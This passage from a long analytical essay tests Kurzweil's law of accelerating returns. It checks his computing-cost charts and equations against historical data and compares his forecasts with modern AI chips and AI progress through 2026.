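In a note under the chart in the book, he explains that he kept to the era of programmable computers so that the machines would be as comparable as possible. This is sensible, because tabulators and adding machines fit badly on the same scale as computers. He adds that approximations for earlier electromechanical devices show the trend going back at least to the 1880s.

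The first machine on Kurzweil's new chart is almost certainly the Z2. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, LifeArchitect's updates page, Kurzweil says the series begins with relays and names a "Zeus II" of 1939, which must be a mishearing of "Z2". His older list gave the Z2 0.009 calculations per second per $1,000 in 1998 dollars, or about 0.000005 per 2023 dollar. That is close to the 0.000007 he now gives for the 1939 machine.

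Kurzweil's new chart starts in 1939, which removes nearly all of his disagreement with Nordhaus. In the talk, Kurzweil put the total gain since then at 75 quadrillion-fold, or 46 percent a year over 85 years. Nordhaus's average from 1945 to 2006 is 45 percent. The line on the new chart is roughly straight, whereas the old one curved upward. A slow period followed by a fast one would produce such a curve, so at least part of the old chart's acceleration may have come from the slow decades before the war.

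The remark about the 1880s is harder to accept. If the straight line continued backward from the Z2 at 46 percent a year, a machine of 1890 would have done about 5 billion times less calculation for the money than the Z2. The census tabulator's estimated rating is two-thirds of the Z2's. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the tabulator would still be more than a million times above the line.

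## Why would growth continue when one technology replaces another?

In Nordhaus's figures, rapid growth began at about the time engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, and it continued through the later moves to transistors and chips. Each of these technologies has its own physical limits, so it isn't obvious why growth continued when one replaced another. Kurzweil offers the most ambitious explanation, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He means it to cover the decades before the war as well.

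### A chain of S-curves

According to Kurzweil, each technology follows an S-shaped curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits. As progress slows, pressure builds for something better, and a successor that is just starting to improve quickly takes over. He thinks this has happened at least four times in computing.

In the usual formula for an S-curve, the growth rate is r × (1 − P/K), where P is the technology's performance, K is its ceiling, and r is the rate at which it would grow without a ceiling. A technology grows at 90 percent of r when its performance is a tenth of the ceiling, and at only 10 percent of r when it reaches nine-tenths.

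The S-curve explains why progress slows within a technology, but a series of S-curves adds up to steady growth only if successors arrive at regular intervals and each improves on the last by about the same factor. Suppose each technology's ceiling is 1,000 times as high as the last one's. If a successor takes over every 20 years, performance grows by an average of 35 percent a year in logarithmic terms. If one successor takes 40 years to arrive, the average for that period drops to 17 percent.

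Kurzweil gives two reasons to expect growth to continue when one technology replaces another. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, for example through computer-aided design tools. And as computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it. Critics compare exponential growth to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil answers that technology's resources are "relatively unbounded", because they consist of its own improving tools, human ingenuity and changing markets.

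He also claims that the time between major technological changes is halving every decade. He is talking about technology as a whole, but in his dates for computing the gaps get longer. He puts relays at about 1940, transistors at about 1947 and integrated circuits at about 1958, and he expected Moore's law to last for sixty years.

### The model, line by line

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. It starts from two assumptions:

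1. V = c₁W. Computing power is proportional to knowledge.
2. dW/dt = c₂V. Knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows at a constant percentage rate, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and computing power grows exponentially with it.

That gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but Kurzweil's data curved upward. He therefore added N, spending on computation, which itself grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V, the total amount of computing power that people buy. Combining the constants into c and writing k for the growth rate of spending gives:

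dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W

To solve this, divide by W and integrate from time 0 to time t. The left side becomes ln(W/W₀) and the right side becomes (c/k)(e^(kt) − 1), so:

W = W₀·exp[(c/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, in which the growth rate of knowledge at any moment is c·e^(kt).

The 2001 essay gives a different solution, with W proportional to (C₃^(C₆t))^(C₇t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals C₃^(C₆C₇t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises linearly with time, as it would if spending also grew linearly. The next table compares the two formulas, with constants chosen so that they agree in years 50 and 100.

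| Year | Growth rate, exponential of t² | Growth rate, double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 150 | 30% | 40% |
| 200 | 40% | 80% |

Kurzweil's conclusion therefore follows from his assumptions but not from the algebra in his essay. He solved the equation correctly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*.

The correct solution has a more serious problem, which is that it implies implausibly high spending on computation in 1900. In the model, the growth rate of computing power rises exactly as fast as spending does. In the curve that Kurzweil fitted to his machines, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or 1.2 percent a year, so spending should have risen at the same pace. Kurzweil put spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which implies about $280 billion in 1900, in 2005 dollars. The 1900 census, surely one of the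 largest users of calculating machines, paid $428,239 to rent them, or roughly $10 million in 2005 dollars.

Real spending must have grown much faster than 1.2 percent a year, but the model gives implausible results when spending grows that fast. If spending had grown by 10 percent a year, the growth rate of computing power would have doubled every seven years. Computing power that doubled every three years in 1930 would have been doubling every day by 2000. Kurzweil could fix this by assuming that each extra dollar adds less knowledge than the one before, which is probably true. But the model could then predict a particular acceleration only after someone had measured how quickly the returns diminish.

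The result also depends heavily on the first assumption. Kurzweil calls it conservative because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If knowledge fed back on itself only a little more strongly, for instance as dW/dt = W², the solution would be W = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. He rejects such equations because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data fit a double exponential. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* found the data too weak to choose between the two kinds of curve.

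He offers a second derivation of the double exponential, based on network effects. If the value of a network with n members is proportional to n × log(n), he suggests, knowledge might grow according to dW/dt = W + W·ln W. If W starts at 1, the solution is exp(e^t − 1), which is again a double exponential, though he had to choose the extra term to get it.

None of these equations has a term for a particular technology, such as relays or tubes, or for a limit on growth. Kurzweil describes the S-curves only in prose. The model assumes that more knowledge always means more computing power, whatever the machines are made of, so it can't explain why growth continues when one technology replaces another. The evidence for that has to come from the changes of technology themselves.

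### Had relays reached their limit?

The move to vacuum tubes is the most important transition to examine because Kurzweil's claim about the years before 1945 depends on it. If his mechanism was at work, relay computers should have improved for a while, their improvement should then have slowed, and engineers should have turned to tubes in response.

The dates don't fit very well with the idea that a new technology takes over once the old one stalls. Ceruzzi dates Bell Laboratories' relay computers from 1937 to 1946. The US Army signed the contract for ENIAC, an electronic calculator, in June 1943, before the public had seen the Harvard Mark I and before Bell had finished its largest relay machine. Relay computers were only a few years old by then, so nobody had watched them improve for decades and then stall.

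Relay calculators may never have had much room to get faster. *Electronics, Technology and Computer Science, 1940-1975* puts the machines of Stibitz and Zuse at three to five operations a second, and the Mark I at a similar speed. Bell's first and last relay calculators added at about the same speed. Ceruzzi considers the Bell series the best that anyone could do with relays. Telephone companies had already been using relays for decades, so the builders of calculators started with a mature part. Relays also have moving parts, which limit a machine's speed however good the rest of its design is.

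Relays had in a sense reached a limit, and anyone who wanted a thousand times the speed needed a different part. But this limit had existed since the first relay computer, so it can't explain why engineers switched in 1943 rather than 1935 or 1955.

Engineers already had suitable tubes. Flowers had built telephone equipment with thousands of tubes in 1934, nine years before the ENIAC contract. They seem to have lacked a customer who needed that much arithmetic and would take the risk of paying for it.

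### Who paid for the change

For ENIAC, that customer was the US Army, which needed firing tables for its guns. According to the National Museum of the United States Army, the calculations had to allow for wind, humidity, air density, shell speed and gunpowder temperature. Tables that worked in rainy Germany were useless in Algeria, and every new weapon needed its own. Large groups of women calculated the tables on mechanical desk calculators but couldn't keep up with demand.

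J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, of the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School, submitted their proposal for ENIAC on April 8, 1943. The Army approved it the next day, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Work begins on ENIAC*. The Franklin Institute's *Case Files* describes the idea of an electronic computer as "absurd" by the standards of the time, and says the wartime "climate of desperation" helped it win funding. History of Information reports that rumors of a "white elephant" suited the Army's need for secrecy.

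The first contract was for $61,700 and six months of research. According to a U.S. Army Ordnance history, nine supplements extended the work into 1946 and raised the total to $486,804.22, nearly eight times the original sum.

For that money, ENIAC did 5,000 additions a second, or about 10 for every $1,000. Bell's first relay calculator, at Kurzweil's price of $20,000, did about 0.17 for every $1,000. ENIAC therefore did roughly sixty times as many additions a second per dollar of purchase price, even though it was an experimental machine that had cost far more than planned. The comparison leaves out running costs, which were high for a machine with 17,468 tubes, but probably not high enough to cancel a sixtyfold advantage.

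No business had already built a machine like ENIAC, probably because it couldn't buy just a fraction of one. An insurance company with $20,000 to spend could have had a relay calculator. ENIAC offered more computing for the money, but it cost half a million dollars, and many engineers expected it not to work. The Army had enough arithmetic to keep such a machine busy, and it stood to lose far more than the money if its guns missed.

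The switch from relays to vacuum tubes probably happened when it did because of the war, but the money went to tubes because relays were slow. British engineers building Colossus turned to tubes for a different problem at about the same time, which is some evidence that electronic computers would have come eventually.

Opinion of electronic computing changed quickly once ENIAC worked. ENIAC became the public example because Colossus stayed secret. *The Electronic Computers Part 4 The Electronic Revolution* (2017) describes how the engineering establishment's scepticism disappeared after 1945, and how a 1945 report on EDVAC, ENIAC's planned successor, gave later designers a template. Ceruzzi adds that by 1950 it was clear that computers had to be electronic.

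This history supports part of Kurzweil's account, but only for the period after the war. Before 1945, Zuse worked in isolation and the important parts came from the telephone and radio industries, so knowledge about computers wasn't accumulating as Kurzweil's second equation requires. After the war, conferences and published designs let each group start from what the others had learned. That could help explain why Nordhaus finds rapid growth only from the mid-1940s. The move to tubes started that growth, whereas Kurzweil's account requires it to have continued earlier exponential growth.

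### Three rival explanations

Growth may also continue because manufacturers improve as they make more of a product. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Economists now call this Wright's law. Cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is the number of units made so far. If costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling, b is about 0.32.

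Wright's law can look exactly like exponential progress over time. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by a fifth, costs fall by about 7 percent a year. Production of office calculating machines doubled about every three years between the 1890s and the 1910s, but by Nordhaus's figures, the median cost of computing fell by only about 1 percent a year before the war. Clerks' wages may account for some of the gap, since making more adding machines doesn't lower them.

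After the war, Wright's law has the opposite difficulty. Costs fell by about 36 percent a year in the first post-war decade (45 percent in logarithmic terms). With the same 20 percent saving per doubling, cumulative production would have had to double every six months to produce that fall. The law also can't explain ENIAC's jump in speed, because the builders had no earlier ENIACs to learn from. Experience with making radio tubes must have helped, but including it makes the answer depend on what one counts as the product.

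Industry planning is a second possible explanation. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, a head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chip companies, equipment makers and their suppliers need to know when the next generation is coming, and a shared timetable lets them invest at the same time. Tuomi describes the industry's 2001 roadmap, which ran to 2016. Its contributors warned that most known techniques would be at or near their limits within 10 to 15 years, but they still assumed in their plans that Moore's law would roughly continue.

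Such plans may well have kept chip makers on schedule, but industry-wide roadmaps date only from the 1990s. The cost of computing was already falling at a logarithmic rate of more than 40 percent a year in the decade before Moore's 1965 paper, when the makers of tube computers had no timetable to follow.

Governments also paid for several risky first steps. ENIAC is the clearest case, and Tuomi notes that Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments created the first chip in reaction to a US Army program for stacking components into modules. Public money could explain why new technologies got started, but not the decades of improvement that followed, when most buyers were businesses and households.

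### Tuomi against Kurzweil

Tuomi attributes the chip industry's rapid progress to special economic conditions. He argues that for most of the industry's history, the supply of technology ran ahead of what users had asked for. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, who later founded Intel with Moore, sold chips for much less than they cost to make because he expected the cost to fall. The rest of the industry did the same, which works only if new customers keep appearing.

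New uses for chips did keep appearing, though sometimes only just in time. Between 1965 and 1968, manufacturers could build chips more complex than they could find a use for. Moore recalled discussing how to design several hundred new types of part a week, in batches of perhaps 10 to 100. Pocket calculators and memory chips ended the crisis because manufacturers could sell huge numbers of a single design. The microprocessor went further by leaving much of the design work to programmers. Tuomi lists the IBM PC in the mid-1980s and the internet in the mid-1990s as later sources of renewed demand.

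He disagrees with Kurzweil, maintaining that this progress took place without accelerating resources. Kurzweil replied that every technology has its own special conditions, and that resources for computing did grow exponentially.

Kurzweil seems to be right about resources, and some of the best evidence is in Tuomi's own paper. Moore calculated in 1979 that the cost of designing a chip was doubling every two years. In the mid-1980s Intel estimated that it would need $400 million of new facilities to compete in the next generation of memory chips, and decided to leave the business instead. By 2002 a new factory cost $2 billion. That fivefold rise is about 10 percent a year, or perhaps 6 percent after inflation. Either rate is several times the 1.2 percent that Kurzweil's model allows, so his reply to Tuomi is also evidence against his own equation.

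Tuomi's point about special conditions is harder to judge. Every success has particular causes, and listing them doesn't prove that another success won't follow. But Kurzweil has to show that new markets arrive regularly because computing improves, rather than by luck. The PC supports his case, since nobody could have sold one without cheap chips. Tuomi gives more weight to inventions made outside the chip industry, and doubts that the industry can grow faster than ordinary demand once it makes up more than a few percent of the economy.

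### How to tell the explanations apart

When time, production, spending and knowledge all grow steadily together, any of them can seem to be the cause of falling costs. The useful evidence comes from periods when they grow at different rates. If production stalls in a recession but costs keep falling at the old rate, that counts against Wright's law. If the fall in costs slows about as much as production does, the passage of time is a poor explanation.

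Comparing types of semiconductor is another way to test these explanations. A speaker at the symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) said that prices had fallen fastest for microprocessors, memory and similar digital chips, and only a little for analog devices and light-emitting diodes. All of these draw on the same general knowledge of semiconductors, so that knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Production figures for each type would help to show whether prices fell fastest where output grew fastest. The planning explanation could be tested in the same way, by checking which types the industry's roadmaps covered.

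Prices also fell at different rates within a single technology. In figures that Tuomi cites, memory prices fell by about 41 percent a year in the late 1970s but by only about 19 percent a year from 1986 to 1996. Microprocessor prices fell by 12 percent in 1988 and 66 percent in 1995. Researchers could compare these changes with spending on new factories, growth in output and the arrival of new customers.

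Kurzweil's mechanism predicts that the old technology slows down first, then research money moves, and then the successor takes over. Relays and tubes don't show that order. Tubes and transistors may not either, because Kurzweil dates the transistor to about 1947, when electronic computers had barely begun, and Nordhaus's figures show costs still falling rapidly between 1945 and 1955. Annual records of research spending on tubes and transistors through the 1950s would show whether the money moved because tubes had little room left for improvement or because transistors were already better.

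## How have forecasts from the long curve turned out?

Forecasters can extend the curve of computing power into the future without knowing why computing improves. Kurzweil extended it with the formula he fitted to his twentieth-century machines, in which $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. For 2026, the exponent is 6 × 3.4^1.26 − 11, or about 17.04, so $1,000 should now buy about 10^17 calculations per second.

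| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1940 | 0.06 | 2.5 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 10^17 | 10.5 months |

Only the last two rows are forecasts, because Kurzweil published the formula in 2001. Between 2000 and 2026 it requires a 44 million-fold improvement.

One of Kurzweil's assumptions makes the result harder to score. He writes that his figures from 2000 onward count the calculations needed to imitate connections between neurons, and he assumes that each takes at most a hundredth of the computing an ordinary calculation does. If so, his 10^17 for 2026 equals at most 10^15 ordinary calculations. But his formula has no hundredfold jump in 2000, when the unit is supposed to change. He also wrote that computing was gaining one MIPS (a million instructions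 per second) per $1,000 every day. Around 2000, the formula gives a gain of about five MIPS a day without the hundredfold adjustment and one every 18 days with it, so his remark fits the unadjusted figure somewhat better.

### The forecast against real chips

The formula is in 1998 dollars. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so a fair comparison uses the computing power that about $2,000 buys today.

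Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, publishes the average performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies buy each quarter. It measures performance in bit-operations per second, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, one dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing by eight converts this to 8-bit operations, which much AI work uses, so $2,000 bought 3.5 × 10^14 of those per second.

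The next table adds two consumer graphics cards from 2023, with prices and speeds from the forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* and its comments. In the last two columns, a number above 1 means the forecast was too high.

| Hardware | Precision | Calculations per second for $1,000 (1998 dollars) | Forecast ÷ actual | The same, with the hundredfold allowance |
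|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600 ($270), 2023 | 32-bit | 1.5 × 10^14 | 72 | 0.7 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 ($1,600), 2023 | 8-bit | 7.7 × 10^14 | 14 | 0.1 |
| Average AI chip, early 2023 | 8-bit | 1.4 × 10^14 | 76 | 0.8 |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025 | 8-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | 310 | 3.1 |
| Google TPU v6e, end of 2025 | 8-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 120 | 1.2 |

The last two rows use the formula's value for 2026. Epoch AI ends its series in 2025 because later sales figures are incomplete, but another year of growth at the recent rate would cut the 310 only to about 210.

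Without the allowance, the forecast was far too high by 2023, and the gap has since widened. With it, all three 2023 entries exceeded the forecast, but the average AI chip at the end of 2025 reached only a third of the forecast level.

The allowance is hard to justify for the 8-bit figures, though, because they already include the speedup from simpler arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090 does 83 trillion general-purpose calculations a second and 661 trillion 8-bit ones, so it is eight times as fast at neural-network arithmetic. Dividing the forecast by 100 as well counts that speedup twice. The AMD card's 32-bit figure avoids the double counting, but the hundredfold speedup Kurzweil assumed is still about twelve times what the RTX 4090 delivers.

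The comparison also favours Kurzweil because the speeds are theoretical maximums from specification sheets. In addition, Epoch AI prices only the chip on its card or module, whereas Kurzweil priced whole machines. Google's chip looks especially cheap because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not what an outside customer would pay.

### Brains and supercomputers

Kurzweil's most memorable forecasts concern the human brain. He estimates that it performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

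| Forecast in 2001 | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's Blue Gene reaches 10^15 calculations a second | 2005 | It reached 2.8 × 10^14 that year, and another IBM machine, Roadrunner, passed 10^15 in 2008 |
| A supercomputer matches one brain | 2010 | China's Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10^16 in 2013 |
| $1,000 buys one brain's worth | 2023 | $1,000 in 1998 dollars bought about a fifty-seventh of that in average AI chips at the end of 2025 |
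| Moore's law ends | No later than 2019 | Chip makers were still adding components after 2019, though more slowly |

The Blue Gene figure was a projection for a machine IBM was already building, so it is a weak test of the curve. Both supercomputer forecasts came true about three years late. Supercomputers do 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more demanding than imitating a neural connection, so Kurzweil's allowance is easier to justify here. With the full hundredfold allowance, Blue Gene matched his brain estimate in 2005, five years early.

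The $1,000 forecast has done much worse. At the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year reported by Epoch AI, a brain's worth of 8-bit arithmetic will cost $1,000 in about 2036. A government that wants a faster supercomputer can buy more chips, but a forecast about $1,000 can come true only if each dollar buys more computing power. In the same essay, Kurzweil said that personal computers would match the brain "by around 2020", but his own formula gives only about a seventeenth of a brain for that year.

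He argued that even a large error in the brain estimate would move the date by only a few years. On his curve, a tenfold error in 2026 moves it by about three years, but with growth of 49 percent a year it moves it by nearly six. The estimate could also be too high, which would help his forecast. A commenter on the forum post thought fewer than 10 calculations per second per connection was more realistic than 200. At exactly 10, the target falls to 10^15 and the date moves to about 2028.

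### Slower growth since 2000

Kurzweil expected doubling times to keep shortening after 2000, but for ordinary processors they lengthened. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued Nordhaus's work with industry speed tests and chip prices from 2000 to 2022. Like him, they let the growth rate change at fixed dates, here 2005 and 2015. Their percentages are easy to misread because they come from base-10 logarithms. Their 8 percent a year for graphics chips means that the computing a dollar buys rose by 21 percent a year. The next table converts their figures.

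| Period | Ordinary processors: yearly rise and doubling time | Graphics chips: yearly rise and doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57%, 1.5 years | No figures |
| 2005–2015 | 23%, 3.4 years | 39%, 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3%, 21 years | 21%, 3.7 years |

The 3 percent is an average of four tests and probably understates the progress. On one of them, which times a single task that uses numbers with fractions, the cost of computing rose by about 15 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton suspect that demand from AI and chip shortages after 2020 helped to push it up. On the other three tests, the cost fell by an average of about 9 percent a year.

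Heat caused much of the slowdown in processors. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption, a regularity called Dennard scaling. After it ended, chips could not run much faster without overheating, so their clock speeds stalled. In 2001, Kurzweil had counted on faster circuits as well as more transistors.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on one chip, which helps when the work divides into independent tasks. Between 2000 and 2022, the cost of computing fell almost 1,000-fold on tests of total throughput, but only a little more than tenfold on tests of how quickly a computer finishes one task. Kurzweil's formula requires a two-million-fold improvement over the same years.

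Graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, kept the overall decline going. How much they helped depends on their share of all computing, and nobody has good figures for that, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. They got yearly gains of 4 to 21 percent for all chips together from 2015 to 2022.

Other estimates show slower growth in the 2010s. According to AI Impacts, computing per dollar grew tenfold about every four years in the quarter-century before 2015, or 78 percent a year. For the cheapest hardware from 2011 to 2017, it found that a tenfold gain took 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26 percent a year. In an older study of graphics chips, Epoch AI found that computing per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, and about every two years for chips used in machine learning.

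Growth has since picked up. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, after inflation, grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. The fitted formula requires growth of about 117 percent a year over this period, well above the estimated 49 percent.

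Memory prices may have slowed the improvement in 2026. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI reports that AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's output of this memory in 2025, and that prices spiked in early 2026 when demand exceeded supply. Memory made up an estimated 63 percent of AI chip component costs at the end of 2025 (range 54 to 73 percent), according to Epoch AI figures reported by the Korean news site Digital Today. If memory prices rose by half, component costs would rise by nearly a third. Nvidia could absorb some of that increase because it sells its chips for much more than they cost to make.

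### Changing chips near the end of the chart

Jurvetson's 2024 chart shows no such slowdown. It includes only the best machine of each period, so it switched from ordinary processors to graphics chips when the processors fell behind, and then to chips designed for neural networks.

The kind of arithmetic being measured changes along with the chips. Jurvetson describes Nvidia's Hopper as a transitional design with 8-bit performance that suits AI models. Using the RTX 4090's 8-bit rating instead of its general-purpose one makes the same card look eight times as fast. Manufacturers also quote a higher speed for networks in which the chip can skip half of the numbers, and using that rating makes the card look sixteen times as fast. A sixteenfold difference takes up only about 6 percent of the height of Jurvetson's chart, so hardly anyone would notice it, but over ten years it would add 32 percent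 a year to the apparent growth.

The switch does benefit neural networks, which work well with low-precision numbers, so their owners pay less for the same result. But most other programs gain nothing from it. Epoch AI's bit-operations partly correct for this by counting an 8-bit operation as a quarter of a 32-bit one, which reduces the RTX 4090's eightfold advantage to twofold. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout, which keeps the comparison consistent but, according to its notes, may understate what AI developers get.

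The last dot on Jurvetson's chart is a prediction of what a chip from the company Mythic might do in 2026 if the firm used a newer manufacturing process. Mythic makes analog chips, a technology in which Jurvetson has said he invested. He put the total improvement at 10^19-fold in 2023 and 10^21-fold in 2024. Hardware that improves by about half each year can't account for a hundredfold rise in one year. Each mark on his axis represents a factor of 100, so he may have counted one more mark.

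### A thousandfold by 2030?

The 2023 forum post relied on the same long curve. Its author expected computing to become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, whereas growth at a constant rate would make it about ten times cheaper. The author admitted not knowing how this could happen, but thought a new technology might restore the trend.

The thousandfold figure is too high even if the curve holds, because Kurzweil's formula gives a rise of about 260-fold from 2023 to 2030. When a commenter asked how to get 1,000-fold in seven years, the author replied that the number was approximate and came partly from looking at the plot.

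Another commenter, a former chip designer, objected that growth was slowing. By their count, the first hundredfold improvement after 1997 took six years, the next nine, and the latest eleven. A third critic pointed out that transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and perhaps 100 times that in practice to avoid errors. Stacking more layers on a chip adds transistors but doesn't make each one more efficient.

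The author answered that prices can fall even if chips don't improve. Nvidia's margins leave some room for this. In the financial year to January 2024, it had revenue of $61 billion and an operating profit of $33 billion, so selling at cost would have slightly more than doubled the computing power its customers got per dollar. AMD, which made the card at the end of the author's curve, earned only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion, so it had almost no room to cut prices.

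The average AI chip improved 2.5-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025. To reach 1,000-fold by the end of 2030, it would have to improve another 400-fold, more than tripling every year. The tenfold forecast looks much closer to coming true. If the average chip improves 49 percent a year, it will reach tenfold in mid-2029.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Since 1999, Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI by 2029. Part of his argument uses the curve to estimate when enough computing will become affordable, but he never claimed that hardware was sufficient. In the 2001 essay, he expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design. He also predicted that computers would be able to read by the 2010s and could then read all the world's literature. The prediction about reading is much closer to what happened, since companies train today's AI models on enormous amounts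 of text and don't copy scanned brains.

The 2029 date looks far more plausible than it did two years ago. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked eighteen months of forecasts and found that most were too slow. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems.

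AI can also do much longer tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that the best public models have reached up to 27 hours.

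Progress is less impressive where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolating METR's measure gives task lengths 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those seen at Google. If Naam is right, AI may still fall short of people at much ordinary work in 2029. But he is disputing how far models have already come, and they could still improve a lot in three years.

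### How much did cheaper chips contribute?

AI developers can get more computing either because chips become better value or because they spend more. Epoch AI's sales figures separate the two:

| | Early 2023 | End of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips per quarter (2025 dollars) | $3.8 billion | $60 billion | 16-fold |
| Performance per dollar (early 2023 = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5-fold |
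| Total performance bought per quarter | 1 | 40 | 40-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for one-quarter. If spending had stayed at its 2023 level, developers would have bought only 2.5 times as much computing at the end of 2025 as they did at the start.

Over a longer period, cheaper chips matter much more. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016. If developers had paid as much for performance as the P100 cost, the chips they bought in the last quarter of 2025 would have cost about $2.2 trillion. Nobody would have paid that, so Kurzweil was right that AI needed computing to become much cheaper.

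AI improved faster from 2024 onward, although chips' performance per dollar was barely improving until the middle of that year. Todd lists four drivers of progress: training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts), letting models reason for longer, and software that lets them work as agents. The first three use more computing, but they also depend on new methods. Epoch AI separately found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works well in those fields because a computer can check the answers.

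New methods also get more out of the same computing power. Each year, the price of running a model good enough to reach a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten, while the computing a dollar buys has risen by half. Better algorithms and competition between companies must account for most of the difference.

Some of these gains may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that task length was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing. METR's November figure of one doubling every 3.6 months still equals tenfold growth a year.

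AI may now be the most important new cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed.

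Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes research labor from the computing that researchers need for experiments. He argues that a doubling of speed from extra labor rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing would hold back progress, though a shortage could still do so later. The feedback loop he describes resembles Kurzweil's idea that computers help to build their successors, but it runs through software, and Davidson asks whether it could speed up even with a fixed amount of computing.

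### Would success in 2029 support the early curve?

If AI reaches human level by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a forecast that most experts thought much too early. But that would not show that his curve was right, because the hardware is already behind it by a factor of 100 or more. AI would have arrived on time without the cheap computing he expected, largely because companies spent far more and found better methods, which the curve could not have shown.

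A simpler forecast from 2001 predicted the hardware much better, using no prewar data. According to AI Impacts, Nordhaus found in a draft from that year that computing had improved by an average of 55 percent a year since 1940. The next table applies that rate to the formula's starting value of 2.5 billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000.

| | Kurzweil's formula | 55 percent a year from 2000 | Average AI chip (8-bit) |
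|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^14 (end of 2025) |

The constant-rate forecast comes within a factor of about two in both years. If an 8-bit operation counts as only a quarter of a 32-bit one, the chips fall below this forecast instead, but by no more than a factor of 2.5. Kurzweil's formula did much worse because it bends upward. Slow growth in the decades before 1940 and fast growth in the 1980s and 1990s, which Nordhaus put at about 80 percent a year, both contributed to that bend.

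The early record therefore didn't help Kurzweil predict modern hardware, and it probably made his forecast worse. An AI breakthrough in 2029 would not be evidence of a tabulator's price or speed in 1919. AI Impacts calls growth before the 1940s small and ambiguous. One data set it examined shows a tenfold improvement every 20 years, while Nordhaus's 2001 figures show a decline.

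## When does a long record justify extrapolation?

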